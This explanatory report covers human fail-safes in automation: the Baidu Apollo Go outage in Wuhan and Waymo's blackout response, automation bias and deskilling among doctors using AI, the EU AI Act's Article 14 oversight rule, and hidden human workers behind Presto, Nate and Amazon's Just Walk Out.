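The Wuhan outage affected the whole Chinese industry. In April, three national agencies told cities with robotaxis to review their safety, and regulators stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or move into new cities. Regulators had also frozen permits for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would cost taxi drivers their jobs.

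The review ended in late June, and regulators gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first new permits went to a different company, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

Apollo Go stopped taking bookings in Wuhan the day after the outage. Residents saw its cars on the roads again from early July, some with safety drivers, and by early August people could book rides in three districts. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a cautious restart on suburban roads, away from the centre. Users in one district got rides easily, while those in another waited a long time without finding a car. In November, local authorities said Apollo Go was testing on roads in one zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. Baidu's robotaxi update for the third quarter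 did not mention Wuhan, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

Baidu has said little about what went wrong. On a call with investors in May, its chief executive, Robin Li, spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not name Wuhan, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its investigation's findings. By July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, and by September Baidu had still not explained what failed or what it had changed.

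The public therefore does not know whether a network, a server or software failed first. Baidu also has not explained whether it designed the cars to stop in a live lane when they lost contact, or why some passengers reached help in seconds and others could not. These details matter outside Wuhan because Apollo Go operates in many other cities, where a shared fault could also stop cars.

In August, Baidu changed its terms of service to list network failures, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by booking a ride. By contrast, a draft traffic law that Chinese lawmakers began considering a week later would hold the manufacturer responsible for a car's traffic offences while it is driving itself. A manufacturer that blamed something else would have to prove it.

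### Is it safe to stop in a traffic lane?

For four years, Smith has been asking SAE to set a minimum standard that a stopped car must meet to count as in a minimal risk condition. At present, a company can argue that a car stopped in a busy lane qualifies.

Smith applies the levels of driving automation to robotaxis that request remote assistance. A car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or if it reaches a minimal risk condition. If it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, Smith considers it arguably level 3, because it depends on a person to resolve the situation. The distinction matters because a level 3 system needs someone who is ready to take over, which a remote agent with hundreds of cars in the queue is not.

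A strict minimum standard could also cause harm. A car whose sensors have failed may be safer stopping where it is than crossing two lanes to reach the kerb. In 2023 the Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman because its software tried to pull over after a crash when it should have stayed put. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan cars by saying they had probably stopped deliberately for safety.

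But Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for such cases, because a good driver whose car can't steer would also stop in the lane. A rule could therefore depend on what the car can still do. In San Francisco, the cars waiting for confirmation generally had working sensors, steering and brakes, so they could have turned right or found somewhere to park instead of waiting at the junction. Zhu similarly thought the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

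China may soon require something like this. According to ifeng's commentary, the final draft of a mandatory national standard was completed in June 2026. Under the draft, if a car's connection is unstable or its remote assistance has failed, the car must choose a reasonable course of action using its own systems and cannot leave the problem to remote staff. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept stopping in a traffic lane as reasonable.

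### Emergency plans for fleets

San Francisco asked the Public Utilities Commission to make emergency planning an early priority in its new rules for robotaxis. The city wants each company to write a plan suited to the size of its fleet, in consultation with local agencies, and to test it with them in tabletop exercises and, if a city asks, on the road. Companies would have to update their plans as their fleets grow and tell local authorities how many cars had stopped, where and for how long. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that these rules needed to address, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals and it had already identified improvements.

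Waymo can fix the problem with dark signals by itself, as it says, but the next emergency may combine several problems. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could bring down power and phone networks together, block roads and start fires. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and large numbers of people who depend on robotaxis to get around. A company can't test most of this without the city, because only the city knows which roads its ambulances and evacuees will need.

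Retrieval would be the tightest limit. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars during the blackout, or about six an hour if they worked from noon to 11 pm. At that pace, clearing all 829 cars would take about six days. Waymo could presumably have gone faster, but an earthquake would also slow the tow trucks. NATS faced a similar limit when its staff typed in flight plans by hand, but stopped cars also block roads while they wait to be retrieved.

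Since 1 July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has required robotaxi companies to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. A company can comply by hiring enough people, and a city can easily check whether it has. But reaching someone quickly does not guarantee that the car will be moved. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the supervisors that Waymo's remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, and firefighters then have to move it themselves.

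The county transport authority is also using a federal grant to work with neighbouring Contra Costa County on shared procedures for major emergencies. At the March hearing, the supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to take part.

Smith argues that emergency crews are in effect subsidising the robotaxi companies by doing this work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that the crews had become "default roadside assistance". Waymo agreed at the hearing that the city should not have to rely on them to remove the company's cars, but four months later the fire department was clearing Waymos from traffic around the Presidio.

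## Doctors who check an AI's reading: missed errors, lost skill and the EU's oversight rule

An AI system's failure to spot a tumour is harder to notice than a stopped robotaxi, because the system's output looks the same as when there is nothing to find. Hospitals use AI to read mammograms (breast X-rays), point out growths during bowel examinations and suggest diagnoses, and a doctor usually makes the final decision. As the human fail-safe, the doctor has to catch the AI's mistakes and do the work unaided when the AI is unavailable. Automation bias can make doctors miss the AI's mistakes, and lack of practice can weaken their ability to work without it, so a doctor could do one job well and the other badly.

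### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In an early experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The researchers prepared a rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

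| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. The radiologists never rated the same cases unaided, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a hospital system would make and that no patient's health depended on the answers. So many errors could also have made the radiologists more wary, in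 which case rarer errors might be harder to catch.

In a later experiment with a commercial AI product, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme examine the same 60 cases twice, first without the AI and six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But on 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

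So the readers were not simply following the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram the AI gave three false marks, yet the number of readers who wanted to recall her fell from six to two. The marks had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured them. In both main results, readers also recalled fewer women the second time. The AI reading always came second, so a general reluctance to recall could explain part of each result. Eye tracking gives some support to automation bias, since readers looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47).

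The researchers advised manufacturers to concentrate on missing fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. But a more sensitive setting produces more marks, and readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

Directing a doctor's attention is also how AI helps. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported on an eye-tracking study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. The same effect may leave less attention for areas the AI fails to mark.

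### Which doctors resist wrong advice

In one small study, false alarms from AI did not change how often very experienced doctors rated scans as clear. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI findings of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as clear without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as clear with or without AI. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans under each condition, so the result is less certain than it looks.

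The difference in task may explain why experience protected these readers better than it did Dratsch's. A reader can check a marked blood vessel by looking at it, but a suggested BI-RADS category is an overall judgment, so checking it means repeating the whole assessment. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check, but says that nobody has tested this directly.

Wrong AI advice seems to do less damage when people form their own opinion first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing the AI's reading. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more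 frequent but seemed to make the consequences worse. The tasks in these studies differ too much from Dratsch's to prove that the order made the difference, but asking for the doctor's view first is an easy precaution.

Chatbots that suggest diagnoses are harder to check, because the doctor has to repeat much of the reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to Sánchez, its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received chatbot advice with serious errors in half of its written cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received error-free advice. Errors could therefore still mislead doctors who had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

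Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. So a doctor who overrides the AI more often is not necessarily a better fail-safe.

The hardest errors to notice may be findings the AI leaves out. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and something more urgent, such as air under pressure around a lung. The models nearly always reported the urgent finding when asked for all significant findings, but did so in 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Doctors have the same weakness. In an earlier experiment that Shin describes, 83% of radiologists searching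 chest scans for nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla. A doctor and an AI given the same narrow question could therefore miss the same finding.

### Warnings, probabilities and traffic lights

Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA. Later experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested a related idea and found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But the diseases and tissue samples were fictitious, so participants could not draw on medical knowledge, and the result may not apply to specialists.

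In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. They randomly divided the doctors into two groups and gave both six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it seriously wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

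This is the best evidence so far that a hospital could reduce automation bias without retraining everyone. But three other language models rated the cases, so the remedy partly replaces one model's judgment with that of several. It should work when the models make different mistakes. If they all make the same one, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer and may check it less carefully than with no light.

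### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight growths on the video during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. For a trial the clinics had joined, the AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

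The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other causes are harder to exclude, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no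 data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which could happen if those clinics had an unusually good autumn by chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

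Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the AI left doctors less motivated and focused when it was off. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that once a tool reliably handles one part of an examination, doctors may sensibly move their effort to other parts. They argue that this becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for better trials.

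A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres wide.

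| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with AI. After it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, once adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in Poland. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely for the doctors in the Norwegian trial, but a smaller loss is still possible. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook.

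Both studies could be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI mainly affects attention, a doctor might recover within weeks of losing access to it, and an average over 1,045 later examinations might not show a brief dip in performance. But if the AI failed suddenly, the first patients afterward would be examined during that dip.

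Two other studies are more reassuring but inconclusive. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that doctors maintained their detection rates without AI, but ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors.

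### Better on average, worse as a backup

Large screening programmes provide much stronger evidence of AI's average effect. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In an interim analysis, summarised in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms read with AI needed only one human reader. The AI was therefore replacing many second readers, who are themselves human fail-safes.

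Sánchez reports the trial's final results. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and reading work fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which may include ones that readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare. The trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

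Detection also rose in everyday screening, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in a German study of 463,094 women and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme. Neither study was randomised, so their results are less reliable than MASAI's. For colonoscopy, Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the colonoscopy trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because using it could make doctors worse at working without it and so lower the comparison group's results. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without it in the same months, but they had found them in 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI. The same distortion could affect a breast screening trial if the same radiologists read for both groups.

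Even if the average benefit is real, doctors can get worse at catching what the AI misses. For example, an AI might mark 800 of 1,000 cancers.

| Cancers | Found by doctors alone | Found by doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 800 that the AI marks | 600 | 720 |
| 200 that the AI misses | 140 | 80 |
| All 1,000 | 740 | 800 |

The doctors find 60 fewer of the cancers that the AI misses, a drop similar to the one Taib and colleagues measured. They still find 60 more cancers overall, because the AI marks four times as many as it misses. The totals are close to the MASAI trial's sensitivity figures, although the trial did not break those down by whether the AI had marked the cancer.

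An average can hide the effect of breakdowns in the same way. If the doctors' unaided ability later fell by about a fifth, as in Poland, they would find 590 of the 1,000 cancers when the AI was off. The overall average would stay above the original 740 unless the AI was off more than a quarter of the time. But whenever it was off, doctors would miss 150 cancers per 1,000 that they used to find. A hospital that looks only at its yearly detection rate would see an improvement and might never measure the loss.

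### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include most AI software for reading medical images. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider may build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation using it.

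The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Difficulty for a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | One doctor sees too few cases to spot a pattern |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness may not prevent it |
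| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong answer |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | The doctor needs to be able to judge the case unaided |
| (e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar | The doctor then has to do the work alone |

The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in American hospitals, shows the difficulty with clause (a). Hundreds of hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors using it had not recognised how poor it was, because each saw only one alert at a time.

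Clause (b) is unusual for legislation because it names a psychological bias, but it requires little. A provider could comply by putting a warning in the manual, and a hospital could add a training session. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still reasoned worse when the chatbot was wrong. Clause (d) can also put a doctor in a difficult legal position. Sánchez points out that a doctor might be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting advice that turns out to be right.

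Article 14's fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for mammograms, even though MASAI used reading by two radiologists as its standard. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

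These rules do not bind hospitals yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed changes that moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

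### Green's critique and how to test an overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and by leaving frontline staff to take the blame. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

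Gaube and colleagues concede that oversight is sometimes humanly impossible, and that bad design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose spreading the work over several layers, in which a doctor checks individual results, technical staff watch for patterns across many patients, and compliance officers enforce the rules. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so having a person in place is not enough.

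This would work well for the sepsis case, which the second layer could have caught. It would also have helped in a trial installation of Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the trial showed the AI's threshold needed adjusting to the new data. But extra layers do not make individual doctors better at noticing cancers the AI hasn't marked.

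MASAI compared AI plus doctors with doctors alone, so it doesn't refute Green, even though women did at least as well with AI and fewer human readings. To show how much safety the doctor adds, a trial would also need a group in which the AI decided alone. This is worth testing because, on 115,973 past mammograms in the Google study, the AI by itself identified 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, though it gave slightly more false alarms.

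A hospital could test how well its radiologists catch an AI's errors, but its ordinary records would not be enough. Suppose that eight women in every 1,000 screened have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in five. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see only eight cancers that the AI had missed. A radiologist who catches 70% of these would find five or six, compared with about three for one who catches 40%. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

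A hospital could find out much sooner by mixing old mammograms with known results into a radiologist's practice sets, including some on which the AI had failed, and counting how many the radiologist caught. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with it switched off. Those periods resemble Bainbridge's advice that plant operators keep practising manual control. The two tests would cover both of the doctor's jobs, but Article 14 requires neither and sets no minimum score.

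## Presto, Nate and Amazon's Just Walk Out: automation done partly by hidden workers

Patients generally know that a doctor looks at their scans, but customers of some automated services do not know that a person is involved. A worker thousands of miles away may enter their drive-through order or check what they took from a shop without tills.

Hidden workers can play three roles that look the same to the customer. They may label recordings of purchases afterwards to improve the software, without affecting those purchases. They may correct the system by settling doubtful cases before the customer gets a result. Or they may do the whole task while the company calls the product automatic. One way to tell these roles apart is to ask what would happen if all the workers stopped working.

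| What the workers do | If they all went home |
|---|---|
| Label recordings afterwards | Orders would go through as usual, but the software would improve more slowly |
| Correct the system live | Some orders would be wrong, late or stuck |
| Do the whole task | No order would go through |

Only the workers who correct the system in real time are human fail-safes. Labellers act too late to help the customer, and workers who do the whole task have no automated system to back up.

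### Presto: a person for every order

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants a voice system called Presto Voice that took drive-through orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, described how the system worked in its case *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

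Presto first installed its own technology in restaurants in September 2022. The software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to an agent, usually in the Philippines or India. The agent entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. This version could not process any order without an agent. In June 2023 Presto began testing a better version at a few restaurants, where agents still had to enter about 70% of orders. Most of the other restaurants kept the original version until at least December.

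Presto told investors in five filings that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but this counted only interventions by restaurant staff. The rate could be 95% even if agents in Manila typed in every order. When Presto published fuller figures in December 2023, this rate averaged only 85% across the restaurants using its own technology.

Presto based its earlier figures on performance data from another company, Hi Auto, whose technology powered every Presto Voice unit in commercial use until September 2022. Presto had not checked the data independently and did not make clear to investors how much it relied on Hi Auto.

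Several Presto executives saw the danger, and in January 2023 one objected that the company was advertising high accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after learning that the SEC was investigating. By then it had raised about $65 million in two share sales.

The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, taking into account its poor finances and its cooperation. The fraud provision the SEC applied requires only negligence, so the settlement did not establish that Presto intended to deceive anyone. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares. In January 2025 Presto Automation (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would run the business privately as Presto Phoenix.

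Presto also introduced a version called Pure AI, which passes an order it cannot complete straight to the restaurant's staff. This makes the human fail-safe visible again and removes a step that caused delays. But unless the software improves, the staff will get the difficult orders that remote agents used to handle.

### Nate: a claimed 93% and an alleged zero

Albert Saniger, the founder of the New York start-up Nate, faces much more serious accusations, which no court has yet tested. Nate promised that its app would buy an item from any online shop with one tap, choosing the size, filling in the address and payment details and confirming the purchase. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors.

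In February 2020 an investor asked how often a person had to get involved. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger answered that "success ranges from 93% to 97%", and that it was above 99% on the shopping sites that mattered most. In reply to that question, his answer implied that people rarely had to help, although "success" by itself could simply mean that the purchase went through.

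The SEC alleges that contract workers were completing virtually all of Nate's orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, as Nate finished raising another $34 million, an employee allegedly told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The SEC also alleges that demonstrations were staged, with engineers standing by to complete test purchases, and that Saniger gave the engineers potential investors' email addresses so that staff could process those investors' orders promptly.

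Federal prosecutors make similar allegations in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a 2025 statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. They say Nate used hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre and that every order needed human help. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate, calling the data a trade secret, and told investors that the AI needed help only with "edge cases".

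Nate did automate some purchases from autumn 2021, but with bots, simpler programs that work only on websites they have been set up for. Saniger had dismissed bots in his pitch to investors because they crash whenever a shop changes its site. The technology publication The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. According to the SEC, investors lost almost everything, while Saniger had sold $3 million of his shares.

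In April 2025 prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC sued him separately. He pleaded not guilty that December and was free to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) described both cases in June as still at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and a conference was set for 5 November.

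### Amazon: 700 reviews for every 1,000 sales

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out which shopper took which item, then sends a receipt after the shopper has left. The Information reported in 2023 that more than 1,000 people in India worked on it in mid-2022. Retail Insight Network quotes the reporter's figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50.

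The story got little attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its American grocery shops. Headlines then suggested that Indian workers had watched shoppers live in place of cashiers. The Information complained in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) that other outlets had distorted its findings. It had reported that the workers labelled images and video to train the software and double-checked some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of workers but accepted that they did both jobs.

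Amazon (2024) denied that staff watch live video to produce receipts. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, explained the staff's role more fully in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. The software calculates a confidence score for whether a particular shopper took a particular item. If the score falls below a threshold, a person may check the video before the receipt goes out. Staff also review a sample of cases near the threshold, because the system cannot audit itself. Kumar said that these two kinds of review together affected only a small share of receipts.

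Kumar said the figure of 700 "sounds high" but acknowledged that staff had labelled a large share of early purchases in the bigger shops. He said they did this after the purchases, to train the software. Amazon put the team at "way less than 1,000" people, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024).

So Amazon used both labelling and live correction, and the dispute is about how much of each. The reported 700 reviews per 1,000 sales do not settle it, because one complicated purchase could need several reviews, so people may have reviewed fewer than 70% of purchases. The low internal target suggests that Amazon saw the reviews as a cost to reduce, but a company would also expect to label less as its software improved. Amazon could settle this by publishing the share of receipts that people check before customers get them, which Kumar declined to give.

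Amazon replaced the system in its American grocery shops with Dash Carts, trolleys that scan items and display a running total. Kumar said that people on a big shopping trip wanted to see what they were spending, and that the trolleys were cheaper because their cost depends on the number of shoppers rather than the size of the shop. Rearranging a shop would also have meant retraining much of the Just Walk Out software. Retail Insight Network attributes the change to the cost of labelling, a reason Amazon did not give.

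Just Walk Out remained in use in smaller places, such as stadium kiosks and airport shops, where people buy a few things in a hurry. In April 2024, other businesses were using it at more than 140 sites. In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, but it continued to offer Just Walk Out to other businesses.

### When automation saves labour

The intervention rate largely decides whether a system saves any work. Suppose a restaurant employee earns $18 an hour and spends a minute on each drive-through order, at a cost of 30 cents. A voice system costs 10 cents per order, and a helper needs a full minute for each order it cannot complete. Then

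cost per order = 10 cents + intervention rate × cost of a minute's help.

The table compares helpers who earn the same $18 an hour with overseas helpers who earn $6.

| Intervention rate | Human work per 100 orders | Cost per order, helpers at $18 an hour | Cost per order, helpers at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voice system | 100 minutes | 30 cents | Not applicable |
| 100% | 100 minutes | 40 cents | 20 cents |
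| 70% | 70 minutes | 31 cents | 17 cents |
| 20% | 20 minutes | 16 cents | 12 cents |
| 5% | 5 minutes | 11.5 cents | 10.5 cents |

If helpers earn the same wage as the employee they replace, the system pays for itself only when the rate of human help is below two-thirds. At 70%, the rate in Presto's pilot, it saves some labour but costs slightly more than the employee did. With lower-paid helpers, it saves money even at 100%, when people do as much work as before. That saving comes entirely from lower wages, so a restaurant whose costs fall can't assume that the software is doing the work.

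Real helpers may also need more than a minute, because they join an order that has already gone wrong. If each intervention takes 90 seconds, a 70% rate means 105 minutes of work per 100 orders, more than with no automation. Helpers also have to be on shift for the lunch rush and may have little to do afterwards.

Investors care about the rate because they expect a software company to grow without hiring in proportion. In this example, a million extra orders would require nearly 17,000 hours of human work at a rate of 100%, but only about 830 at 5%. A company pays for labelling, by contrast, to build the software, and can cut back later. Amazon's 700 reviews were largely an investment if they were mostly labelling, but if they were mostly checks on receipts, Amazon would have had to keep paying for them as sales grew.

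### Honest engineering and deception

Relying heavily on human agents early on is often a sensible way to build such a system, because speech software learns from real orders, and a company can collect those only by serving real customers. An agent who types in the correct order while the customer waits keeps the service working and creates a training example. Presto made modest progress in reducing the share of orders that involved agents from 100% to 70%.

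A low rate of human review isn't always a good sign either. Amazon could have eliminated its receipt checks by charging shoppers based on the software's output, however uncertain. The review rate therefore means little without the error rate, and a cautious company that sends every doubtful case to a person will look less automated than a careless one.

The arrangement becomes deceptive when a company misdescribes it to someone whose decision depends on the truth. Presto could have told investors that agents entered every order and that it hoped to need fewer of them. Many would still have been interested, though perhaps at a lower price. Instead it presented that hope as already achieved and chose a measure that left out its own agents. The allegations against Saniger go further, because he is accused of staging a demonstration and hiding the dashboard, which are hard to explain as careless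 wording. Keeping the rate secret, as the robotaxi companies do, is less serious than misstating it, but it forces outsiders to take claims of progress on trust.

The home-robot maker 1X has been more open about its remote workers. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores, and scheduled the first American deliveries for 2026. If NEO cannot do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, she did not see it do anything without an operator.

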